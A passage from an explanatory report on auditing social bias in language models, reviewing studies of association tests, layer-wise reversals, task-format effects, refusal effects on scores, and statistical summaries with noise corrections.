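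One apparent reversal looks like an error. In the main run, GPT-4 scored exactly −1 for Arab and Muslim names in all 50 repetitions, which would mean it always linked them with positive words and the other names with negative ones. With the two other wordings, it scored 0.21 and 0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. A score of −1 could also arise if the software failed to recognize the names in the answers and counted both shares as zero. Without GPT-4, the average for these names would change from −0.11 to about 0.04.

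Bai and colleagues also tested for bias in decisions. In one prompt, the model writes profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. Again, 19 of 21 stereotypes showed a bias, but this time the exceptions were Buddhism and body weight. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in associations and did not grow with model size.

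When GPT-4 did both tasks in one conversation, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. That would raise a 50% probability to 73%. This link is specific to decisions that closely match the association test, and completing the word list first may have influenced the decision.

### Results for newer models

Later studies suggest that the main associations persist, but new training methods and settings can change their strength. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the 21 stereotypes. The average scores were 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.46 for Llama 3.3 70B. They chose these 15 stereotypes for their consistency in the original study, so the results can't show whether the reversal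 for sexual orientation also persists.

Apsel and Jones then let the models reason before answering. Claude's average fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while Gemini's and Llama's barely changed. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 0.13, but it is a different model from GPT-4.1, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The effect also depended on the topic, so reasoning can change a model's topic profile as well as its overall level of bias. Averaged over the four pairs, the effect was strongest for the association of Black people with guilt, followed by gender and career, and close to zero for skin tone and body weight.

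The word test also showed bias against transgender people, a group that Bai and colleagues had not covered. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, associated eight categories of words with transgender and cisgender people. In most cases, the models paired negative words with transgender people in both English and Spanish. A favorable result for gay people therefore does not reliably predict how a model treats transgender people.

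*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) used a design closer to the original IAT. A model is given one word and must choose between two paired labels, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". In another block, the pairings switch. The test measures how much more often the model sorts words into the right topic when the pairings match the stereotype.

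| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points | 0.2 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.1 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

Career ranks above science in all three models, but this is weak evidence of a shared order. Three models would agree on the order of two topics a quarter of the time by chance, and Claude's intervals for the two topics overlap. With 80 words per block, Claude's career effect amounts to about seven extra errors and its science effect to one or two. Sorting words by topic is also easy for these models, so GPT-5's near-zero effects may mean it made too few errors for the test to detect a bias. Cohen and Kincaid warn that a null result doesn't prove neutrality.

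*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) has since run the word test on GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The study selected models that were already known to associate names with gender, age and ethnicity as humans do, so it can't measure how common these associations are in newer models.

### Gender, race and religion compared

Comparisons between categories raise the same question of whether the order is stable. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, tested six models on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, with 1,000 posts per category in each language. Native speakers wrote the posts, and only the search terms were translations. For each post, a model chose ten times between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version. If it chose the stereotype *X* times out of *k*, the score is

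$$B=\frac{2\,|X-k/2|}{k}$$

Because the score uses an absolute value, it measures how one-sided a model's choices are but not whether they agree with the stereotype. Eight stereotyped choices out of ten give a score of 0.6, and so do two out of ten. A model that chose at random would still score 0.246 on average, because ten random choices usually don't split five to five.

| Language | Gender | Race | Religion |
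|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| French | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.317 |
| German | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.350 |

Religion scored highest in all 24 combinations of model and language. Race scored clearly higher than gender in French and German but slightly lower in English and Spanish. The language with the highest score also varied by topic, with Spanish highest for gender and German highest for race and religion. Profiles also differed between English posts from Canada, where religion scored highest, and those from Australia, where gender did.

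Sun reports no uncertainty intervals for the items. If choices were random, 1,000 posts would give each score a standard error of about 0.006, so a single model's gap of 0.01 between two categories could easily be noise. The gaps in French and German are too large to be noise. But Sun gave all six models the same posts, so the 24 results for religion are not independent. The religion posts may have contained more lopsided choices than the others, since Sun did not match the categories for subject or severity.

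Scores below the random level need a different explanation. The three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored below 0.246 in 11 of their 12 language averages. Such low scores could occur if a model tended to pick the first option and each version came first about half the time. A low score would then reflect a preference for a position rather than balanced treatment of the groups.

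A second recent benchmark, CAB, gives almost the opposite result for religion. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked nine models the same open-ended questions while changing only the user's sex, race or religion. For example, when a co-founder asked how to divide a company's equity fairly, Grok 4 proposed 40% for a man but an equal 33% share for a woman. Another model scored the differences between answers from 1 (no bias) to 5.

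Religion had the lowest score in seven of the nine models and the highest in only one, DeepSeek V3.1. Race scored highest in five models and sex in three. Many of the gaps are small, such as Qwen3's scores of 1.94 for race and 1.95 for sex. But GPT-5 scored 1.66 for race and 1.41 for sex, a gap of about three standard errors.

Staab and colleagues kept questions that had produced biased answers from other models, so each category's average score depends partly on how well that search worked. Comparing category rankings across models is safer, because every model answered the same questions. Like Sun's score, the judge's rating doesn't distinguish bias that follows a stereotype from bias that goes against it.

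In the study by Bai and colleagues, religion showed the weakest bias of four categories and race the strongest. Religion ranked first in Sun's audit but last in most of CAB, so neither rank is a general fact about language models. When every model tested on one set of items ranks the topics in the same order, that order may be due to the items.

### How shared profiles fit with reversals in small models

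Based on these studies, a new model is more likely to link men with science, leadership and careers than to link women with them. The studies don't rule out the reversals that Abramski and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B. But the model doesn't generally reverse gender stereotypes, so that can't explain the results. When Rowe and colleagues tested it, it followed the usual stereotypes overall.

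EuroGEST's topics only partly overlap with those of the other studies. It covers several traits, and in the network study Llama 3.1 also agreed with the stereotype on male-typed traits. But EuroGEST's "men are professional" is about having a professional manner, so it doesn't test whether a model associates engineers with men. EuroGEST also has no direct test of science against arts, or of maths, the topic on which the Turkish word vectors reversed the stereotype. A model could therefore agree with most of EuroGEST's 16 stereotypes and still reverse one about occupations.

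The studies also differ in how they correct for lean. Rowe and colleagues subtract a default rate, and the word test by Bai and colleagues compares both sets of words. The network study reported one-sided scores, so some of its reversals might disappear if it used a stereotype contrast instead.

The measures also use different kinds of evidence. EuroGEST compares the probabilities of whole sentences, while the network study follows links between words in written definitions, where the differences between men and women may be very small. Small models add to the problem. In the main run by Bai and colleagues, career scores for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat were 0.01 and 0.00, and a slight change in the words or prompt could make such scores positive or negative.

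Size can't explain every reversal. Claude 3 Opus was one of the most biased models in the word test, and its reversed result for body weight held under three wordings. To explain the reversals in Llama 3.1, researchers could put the network study's four word lists into EuroGEST's sentence frames and run them on the same model. If the professions were still reversed after correction for lean, the likely cause would be the choice of words or the model itself. If they followed the stereotype, the network method or its lack of correction for lean would be the better explanation.

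## Changes of direction between model layers, test formats and tasks

The choice of method could explain Llama 3.1's reversals, because a single model can give opposite results at different layers, in different test formats and on different tasks. An auditor has to rule out these causes before attributing a change of direction to the topic.

### Warmth and competence across model layers

Common gender stereotypes hold that women are warm and men are competent. In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models for these stereotypes, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.2. They built one axis for warmth and another for competence. To build the competence axis, they averaged the vectors of words such as *capable* and *motivated*, then subtracted the average for words such as *inefficient* and *helpless*. They then placed 100 female and 100 male names on the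 axes, using neutral sentences such as "This is Mary".

Schuster and colleagues found that female names were closer to warmth in all twelve models and male names were closer to competence in ten. The exceptions for competence were GPT-Neo, where female names were closer to both, and OLMo, where the difference was not significant. The result for competence was less consistent when they split it into ability and agency. Ability was significantly linked with men in nine models and agency in seven. They suggest that the broader axes are more robust because those axes use more words.

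They fitted both axes at once, which can change the sign of a score if the axes point in similar directions. The warmth and competence axes may do so, because both are good qualities. Suppose each axis has length 1, the cosine similarity between them is 0.6, and a name projects to 0.5 on warmth and 0.2 on competence. The joint fit gives the name a warmth of 0.59 and a competence of −0.16, because that much warmth alone would produce a competence projection of about 0.36, more than 0.2. On the competence axis alone, the name scores 0.2. Before reporting a reversal, an auditor should check that it also appears with each axis on its own.

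For these results, Schuster and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over all the model layers. When they examined the layers of several models separately, the bias was mostly steady, but its direction was reversed in some first and last layers.

An average across layers can hide such reversals. Llama 3 8B has 32 model layers plus an initial embedding layer. If the gap between male and female names were 0.2 in the first 30 of these and −0.5 in the last three, the average would still be 0.14. The model would appear to follow the stereotype, even though the layers closest to its answer showed the opposite. Layers with longer vectors also have more influence on the average.

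*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, and found a change of this kind late in the network. For florists, hairdressers and some other workers, female associations rose in the middle layers and faded before the output, while male associations for jobs such as firefighter stayed strong throughout.

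The models leaned towards answering "male" but also followed the usual gender stereotypes. When Qwen2-VL had to guess, it answered "female" for 42% of the pictures of seven mostly female occupations and 7% of the pictures of five mostly male ones. With text prompts alone, female associations for jobs such as nurse grew stronger near the final layers, so an auditor can't assume that the fading seen with pictures also happens with text.

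### Choosing a layer before seeing the results

Testing every layer and reporting the most striking one produces false positives, just as testing many topics does. With 33 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 82%. The chance is lower in practice because neighboring layers tend to give similar results.

Which layer to test depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. If a search engine or hiring tool uses vectors from a particular layer, that is the layer to test. If the claim is about the model's answers, the layers that influence those answers are more relevant. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that these can come much later than the layers where a stereotype is easiest to detect.

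If several layers would suit the claim, the auditor can choose between them using words unrelated to gender. Schuster and colleagues checked their averaged vectors by testing whether additional words with known ratings, such as *witty* and *withdrawn*, each fell on the correct side of its axis. An auditor could repeat this check at each layer and pick the most accurate layer before testing the names.

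This check needs a sensible cutoff. GPT-Neo placed only 33% of the competence words correctly with a cutoff of zero, but 71% with the average score as the cutoff, because the scores had all shifted in one direction. Such a shift doesn't change the difference between male and female names, so it can't explain GPT-Neo's unusual result for competence.

If there is no good reason to prefer one layer, the auditor should report them all and correct for the number of tests.

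### Differences inside the model that outputs don't show

A bias in a model's layers is more worrying if it affects what the model does. Researchers can test for this by altering the vectors in those layers and checking whether the output changes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did this with the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They looked for a direction in each model that represents how competent the user is.

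To find it, they wrote one set of sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another from beginners. They subtracted the average vector for the beginners from the average for the experts. If **e** is the resulting vector and **h** is the model's vector at the end of a prompt, the expertise score is

$$E=\mathbf h\cdot\frac{\mathbf e}{\lVert\mathbf e\rVert}$$

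The researchers used a middle layer of each model because earlier research had found that middle layers represent abstract concepts. This is a reasonable way to choose a layer in advance. As a check, they added the user's profession to questions about work. The score was usually higher when the profession matched the question.

They then intervened by adding a multiple of the expertise vector to the model's own vector:

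$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf e$$

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the user as an expert, and a negative α towards treating the user as a beginner. When the models answered questions about work, a positive α produced more complex language and a negative α simpler language. The same vector also changed how often the models recommended hiring applicants for an IT job:

| Model | Pushed towards beginner | No change | Pushed towards expert |
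|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

This is good evidence that the direction can affect decisions, but not that it normally drives them. Without intervention, the applicants Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller found that Llama relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

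To look for bias, they added a statement such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man" to the same questions. They report that race, gender and income affected the expertise scores, while the complexity of the answers varied mainly with income. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The gaps for gender and income varied a lot between professions, so an average over all 20 could hide gaps in opposite directions.

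For income, the expertise score and answer complexity may even differ in direction. Fuentes and Mueller report high expertise scores for low-income users in Gemma 2 9B, but high-income users generally got more complex answers across their models. Answer complexity must therefore depend on more than the expertise score.

The evidence for hidden gender and race bias is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The caption to the main results reports no significant differences by gender or race, which conflicts with the description in the text. The hiring task showed no significant differences either. In Gemma 2 2B, the average expertise score was 34.9 for résumés with women's names and 35.1 for those with men's names.

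The interventions also don't show that gaps this small matter. In the question task, Fuentes and Mueller pushed the models by at least five times the full difference between experts and beginners. A more direct test would be to add only the measured gap between men and women and see whether any decisions change.

The hiring test could also have missed a bias. It used 111 résumés, so each hiring rate for Gemma 2 2B has a margin of error of about 9 points. Comparing decisions on the same résumé would be more precise than comparing overall rates, because each résumé appeared with names from every group.

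### The same models on seven tasks

Changing the format of a test can affect its result as much as changing the layer. Kumar and colleagues gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine types of bias (including gender, race, caste and accent) in seven tasks. The table shows the stereotype scores for two of the models and the range across all seven.

| Task | What counts as stereotyped | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | All seven models |
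|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Choosing the privileged group for a role or resource | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.910–1.000 |
| Question answering | Finding a stereotyped sentence more plausible about the marginalized group | 0.156 | 0.696 | 0.156–0.818 |
| Long-form writing | A bias rating of at least 3 out of 4 | 0.465 | 0.324 | 0.324–0.980 |
| Sentence completion | Text that contains a stereotype | 0.871 | 0.574 | 0.574–0.994 |
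| Fill in the blank | Choosing the group that fits the stereotype | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.989–0.996 |
| Continuing a story | Choosing the stereotyped continuation | 0.149 | 0.245 | 0.146–0.384 |
| Assigning roles | Giving the marginalized person the lower-status role | 0.483 | 0.070 | 0.070–0.984 |

Kumar and colleagues call decisions and question answering "explicit" tasks because a model can easily recognize them as tests of bias. They call the last four tasks in the table "implicit". They conclude in their abstract that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones.

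GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite. It chose the stereotype in every scored decision, but only 57.4% of its sentence completions contained one. Four of the seven models had a higher average on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.156 on question answering fits the conclusion, but its score of 0.910 on decisions doesn't.

Refusals explain part of the mismatch. Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses bias by making models refuse, and the models refused more often on decisions (16.1% on average) than on sentence completion (9.7%). But the stereotype score excludes refusals, and nearly all the remaining answers on decisions were stereotyped.

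The tasks also have different neutral scores. In the story task, the model chooses between a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant continuation, so random choices would score 0.33. A low score can't show a bias against the stereotype, because no option goes against it. For sentence completion, the ideal score is 0, since a text needn't contain any stereotype. The difference between GPT-5.4-mini's scores of 1.00 and 0.574 therefore doesn't measure how much its bias changed.

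Self-grading may have widened this gap. GPT-5.4-mini judged all seven models' responses, including its own, for long-form writing, sentence completion and role assignment, and had the lowest score on all three. On decisions, where fixed rules determined the score, it tied for the highest. Human annotators agreed fairly well with its stereotype judgments overall (kappa = 0.79), but Kumar and colleagues report this agreement by task, not by model. Having a different model grade the same texts would show whether GPT-5.4-mini favored its own responses.

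Another possible explanation for Claude's low score on question answering is that it preferred whichever sentence came second. The sentence about the marginalized group always came first, and choosing it counted as stereotyped, so a model with this preference would appear to go against stereotypes. If Claude scored 0.156 in this order and 0.80 with the sentences swapped, its average would be 0.478, close to neutral. Running every item in both orders would separate a preference for a position from a preference for a group.

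Like the decision test by Bai and colleagues, the role task has the model write two profiles and assign each person a role. But its prompt asks for a choice "based on common societal perceptions", so a model can get a high score by correctly reporting what society believes.

These scores combine all nine types of bias, so they don't show whether a particular gender topic changed direction. Averaged over the tasks and models, gender scored 0.654, between religion (0.581) and political affiliation (0.838). Kumar and colleagues found stronger stereotyping for types of bias with fewer published benchmarks. This holds on average in each model, but not for every pair of types. Kimi K2 scored higher on race (0.784), which has seven benchmarks, than on caste (0.725), which has one.

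### How refusals can reverse a score

Refusals can change the apparent direction of a bias even if no answer changes from stereotyped to counter-stereotyped. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts about personality traits, 60 with the stereotype and 40 against it, for a score of 0.60. After safety training, it refuses 40 of the prompts it had answered with the stereotype, and its other answers stay the same. Now 20 of its 60 answers are stereotyped, so its score falls to 0.33. If it still answered every prompt about professions and scored 0.60 there, an auditor might report that its bias had reversed for traits but not for professions.

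More generally, let *s* be the score without refusals. Let $r_S$ be the share of would-be stereotyped answers that the model refuses to give, and $r_C$ the same share for counter-stereotyped answers. The new score is

$$s'=\frac{s(1-r_S)}{s(1-r_S)+(1-s)(1-r_C)}$$

If the two refusal rates are equal, the score stays the same. If the model mainly refuses to give stereotyped answers, the score falls, and if it mainly refuses to give counter-stereotyped ones, the score rises.

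Auditors usually can't see what a model would have answered, but they can calculate the possible range. If the model refuses a share *r* of all prompts and scores *s'* on the rest, its score without refusals must lie between

$$(1-r)s'\quad\text{and}\quad(1-r)s'+r$$

In the example, the range is 0.20 to 0.60, so the score of 0.33 doesn't establish a reversal. For GPT-5.4-mini's decisions, a refusal rate of 22.9% and a score of 1.00 give a range of 0.77 to 1.00, so the direction would be the same however the model had answered the prompts it refused.

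This reassurance depends on every missing answer being a refusal. Kumar and colleagues list 2,478 decision prompts but only 1,227 scored answers from GPT-5.4-mini, or 49.5%, and refusals account for less than half of the missing answers. Counting all the missing answers lowers the bottom of the range to 0.495, just below neutral. For GPT-OSS-120B, a perfect score of 1.00 comes from only 136 answers. An auditor should report the number of scored answers for each topic as well as the refusal rate.

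In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones. They refused 13.6% of prompts that paired a negative description with a racial group, compared with 3.4% for positive descriptions. For gender, the rates were 3.7% and 0.3%. The difference in refusals had little effect on the scores, because nearly all the remaining answers were stereotyped in both cases. It could matter more for topics where the models' answers are mixed.

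### Do test scores predict behavior in use?

Even a well-designed test may not predict what a model does in an application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word vectors. They made vectors more or less biased by changing the training text or adjusting the finished vectors. After each change, they measured the vectors' bias with WEAT, then measured the bias of systems that used the vectors to work out who a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech.

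No correlation between WEAT and the systems' bias held across all the tests. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun test with word2vec, one method of computing vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute this partly to the words for common careers that WEAT and the pronoun test share. With fastText vectors, the pronoun test showed no significant correlation.

Some of the relationships changed direction. For English hate speech, when the researchers adjusted finished word vectors, WEAT was positively correlated with the gender gap in how much hate speech the system caught. When they changed the training text instead, the correlation was negative. A developer who used WEAT to check a fix could therefore have made the system worse.

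The method of computing the vectors also affected the direction of the system's bias. Before any adjustment, the fastText system's precision (the share of flagged posts that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for posts targeting men than for posts targeting women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

Testing the same occupations doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) used the same 40 occupations, half employing mostly women and half mostly men, in standard tests and in realistic writing tasks called RUTEd ("realistic use and tangible effects") evaluations. The standard tests measured which pronoun a model predicted after an occupation and how well it matched pronouns to occupations. In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English.

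They calculated three measures. If $d_o$ is the probability of a man minus the probability of a woman for occupation *o*, the measures for the writing tasks are

$$\text{skew}=\operatorname{mean}_o(d_o),\qquad \text{stereotype}=\operatorname{mean}_o(t_o d_o),\qquad \text{neutrality}=\operatorname{mean}_o|d_o|$$

where $t_o$ is 1 for mostly male occupations and −1 for mostly female ones. With equal numbers of each, skew is the lean and the stereotype measure is half the stereotype contrast. Neutrality mixes the two. A model with a $d_o$ of 0.4 for every occupation would have a neutrality score of 0.4, and so would one with 0.4 for male occupations and −0.4 for female ones. Only the second model follows the stereotype.

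Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13B model was the least biased on all three measures in the standard tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons: neutrality in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Picking a model at random for each comparison would have identified the least biased one about three times. Results were similar for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a result for bedtime stories may not apply to product research.

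Lum and colleagues treat the standard tests as having no statistical uncertainty, because the prompts are fixed and the probabilities are exact. But rewording the prompts could still change which model ranks first. Seven models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the tests and the tasks. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude more cautiously that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias.

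Questionnaires designed for people have done no better. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. They compared the sexism scores with gendered language in reference letters the models wrote, the racism scores with the neighborhoods the models recommended to Black and White users, and the morality scores with the models' advice on everyday dilemmas. The correlations were weakly positive or negative. Models that produced more biased letters or housing recommendations tended to have lower scores for sexism or racism.

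Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and kindness when writing reference letters for women. Jung and colleagues suggest that a direct question about women triggers safety training, while a request for a letter may not. If so, a low score mainly shows that the model recognizes a sensitive question.

The answers also depended on the order of the options. When Jung and colleagues reversed the scale, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. Small changes in wording or punctuation had much less effect.

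As psychologists would expect, models with higher sexism scores on the questionnaires also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. Agreement between two tests is not enough to show that either one predicts behavior, because both may reflect how a model responds to questionnaires.

Noise makes these relationships hard to estimate. Jung and colleagues' comparison with behavior used only 16 models, after excluding one that didn't follow the instructions. In a sample that small, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. Unreliable measurements would also weaken any correlation, as they do with IAT scores.

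Most of these studies also compare how biased different models or systems are, without checking whether each one's bias has the same direction in the test and in use. To check this for a particular topic, an auditor has to calculate the stereotype contrast in both the test and the realistic task.

The realistic task does not need to be very large. Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts per occupation with the Llama models. With that many texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of skew or the stereotype measure is at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, if every text mentions a man or a woman. This standard error covers only the variation between repeated texts, so the auditor should also vary the occupations and instructions, preferably using requests from the model's real users.

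## Choosing a summary of the results

An audit that covers several topics, wordings and tasks can produce dozens of effects, more than most readers want. Every summary leaves something out, and two reasonable summaries can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Suppose an auditor tests two models on four gender topics. Model A has effects of 0.6, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.6. Model B has an effect of 0.1 on every topic. If $\theta_k$ is the effect on topic *k* and there are *K* topics, three common summaries are

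$$\text{signed mean}=\bar\theta=\frac1K\sum_k\theta_k,\qquad \text{mean absolute effect}=\frac1K\sum_k|\theta_k|,\qquad \text{spread}=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_k(\theta_k-\bar\theta)^2}$$

The auditor could also report the largest absolute effect, or the share of topics with a positive effect:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Higher score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.10 | B | Do the effects follow the stereotype on average? |
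| Share of topics in the stereotyped direction | 50% | 100% | B | How many topics follow the stereotype? |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.55 | 0.10 | A | How large is a typical effect in either direction? |
| Largest absolute effect | 0.60 | 0.10 | A | How large is the worst effect? |
| Spread | 0.55 | 0 | A | How much do the topics differ? |

The first two summaries make Model B look worse than Model A, although all of Model B's effects are small. Model A's strong stereotypes on two topics and strong reversals on the other two cancel out in the signed mean. The share ignores effect size, so an effect of 0.1 counts as much as one of 0.9.

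The signed mean suits a researcher who wants to know whether models absorb society's stereotypes overall, but not an audit of a hiring tool. An applicant whom the tool underrates for an engineering job gains nothing from its opposite bias about personality traits, even though the two biases offset each other in the signed mean. The mean absolute effect or the largest effect is more relevant for that audit.

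Spread alone can't show whether a model is biased, since a model with an effect of 0.6 on every topic has a spread of zero. But it works well alongside the signed mean, because the two together determine the average squared effect:

$$\frac1K\sum_k\theta_k^2=\bar\theta^2+\text{spread}^2$$

This is 0 + 0.305 for Model A and 0.01 + 0 for Model B. A reader can tell from both figures that Model A has large effects in opposite directions, but not which topics they occur in.

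### Cancellation in published results

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, report scores for 30 models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people from different groups. Its bias score runs from −100 (always against the stereotype) to 100 (always with it). On questions that contain enough information to answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and the version trained to follow instructions scored as follows:

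| Version | Gender | Nationality | Ethnicity | Religion | Signed mean | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.17 | −2.01 | −3.31 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 3.47 |
| Instruction-trained | −2.82 | 0.32 | −3.65 | 0.39 | −1.44 | 1.80 |

The signed mean moved further from zero after training, which suggests that bias grew and changed direction, but the mean absolute score roughly halved. These scores are for categories rather than gender topics, but the arithmetic is the same.

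Studies of methods for reducing bias often summarize results from SEAT, a version of WEAT that puts the words into sentences. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) interprets an effect closer to zero as less bias. That is sensible for a single test, but an average can be near zero because large positive and negative effects cancel. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023) avoids this problem by averaging the absolute values of six gender effects, and also reports each one. *RobustDebias* (2026) describes an effect size averaged across several tests and treats values closer to zero as less bias. If that average keeps the signs, Model A would score zero and be rated as unbiased.

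### Counting topics

A count of topics is easy to understand, and auditors can use it even when the effects are on different scales. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter in a handbook for reviews of medical studies, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) accept counting how many effects go in each direction when better data are missing. But they warn that the count doesn't show how large the effects are and gives small and large studies the same weight.

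With few topics, a count is also weak evidence. If a model had no bias, the estimates for four independent topics would all have the same sign one time in eight, so a unanimous result has a two-sided p-value of 0.125. At least six topics must all agree for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Noise also makes unanimous results less likely. If each of Model B's effects had a standard error of 0.2, all four estimates would be positive only 23% of the time.

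McKenzie and Brennan reject a more common method of counting significant results. Suppose two topics both have an effect of 0.3, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2. Only the first is significant, so an auditor would report bias in one topic out of two, even though the topics differ only in how precisely the auditor measured them.

### Noise makes absolute values positive

Taking absolute values stops effects from cancelling, but it also stops errors from cancelling. If a model has no bias on a topic and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard error *SE*, the expected absolute value is

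$$E|\hat\theta|=SE\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80\,SE$$

With a standard error of 0.2, an unbiased model would have a mean absolute effect of 0.16 on average, above Model B's true score of 0.10. Noise would also raise Model B's score, to 0.18 on average. With four topics, the unbiased model would score higher than Model B roughly 40% of the time on the mean absolute effect, but only about 24% of the time on the signed mean. The signed mean is therefore better at detecting a small bias that has the same direction in every topic. Model A's mean absolute effect stays at about 0.55 because its effects are much larger than the noise.

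Noise inflates the largest absolute effect more. For an unbiased model with the same standard error, it averages 0.29 over four topics and 0.42 over sixteen, the number of stereotypes in EuroGEST. Testing more topics would therefore make the model look more biased. A company that tested four topics and rejected any model with an absolute effect above 0.3 would reject an unbiased model 44% of the time.

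Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in summaries of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries they tested, including the average absolute deviation and the gap between the best and worst groups, overstated the true differences. The error grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller and its measured accuracy noisier.

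### Subtracting the noise

For squared effects, the correction is simple. Noise adds the squared standard error to the expected square of each estimate, so the auditor can subtract it:

$$\hat M=\frac1K\sum_k\left(\hat\theta_k^2-SE_k^2\right)$$

If the effects in the example are estimates with a standard error of 0.2, Model A's mean squared effect falls from 0.305 to 0.265. The square root, 0.51, is a typical effect size on the original scale. Model B's mean squared effect falls from 0.01 to −0.03. A squared effect can't be negative, so the negative value means only that the auditor can't distinguish Model B's effects from noise.

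Auditors usually replace negative values with zero, but this brings back some of the upward error. With four topics and a standard error of 0.2, an unbiased model's corrected score would average 0 if the auditor kept the negative values. Replacing them raises the average to 0.011, slightly more than Model B's true mean squared effect of 0.01. Even without this replacement, the score from one small audit is imprecise, because the correction only removes the upward error on average over many audits.

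The correction also depends on a realistic standard error. If the auditor uses 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, the correction removes only a quarter of the noise variance, and an unbiased model will appear to have a typical effect of about 0.17. An auditor can easily make this mistake by treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent items.

Lum, Zhang and Bower apply a similar correction to the variance between groups, subtracting the average squared standard error. For gender topics, this can subtract too much, because the topics share gender words and the errors from those words partly cancel when the auditor compares topics. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, noise adds only half the average squared standard error to the variance, so subtracting the full amount would make the topics look more similar than they are. The correction to the mean squared effect doesn't have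 this problem.

Confidence intervals need a second correction. When an auditor resamples the items, the new estimates scatter around the measured effects, which already scatter around the true ones, so each resample contains about twice the noise. In simulations with no true differences between groups, the 95% intervals that Lum, Zhang and Bower calculated without this correction never contained the true value. With it, the intervals contained the true value at least 93% of the time in all four scenarios tested.

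The correction can change an audit's conclusion. In a model that predicted income from census data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age in how often the model correctly identified high earners. After the correction, both intervals included zero.

### Profiles instead of a single score

Several recent studies replace the single score with a short profile. *BiAxisBias* uses three numbers: how often a model chooses the stereotyped answer, how often its written explanation endorses the stereotype, and how often the two disagree. It had eight models give both a choice and an explanation, then had three of those models judge the explanations by majority vote.

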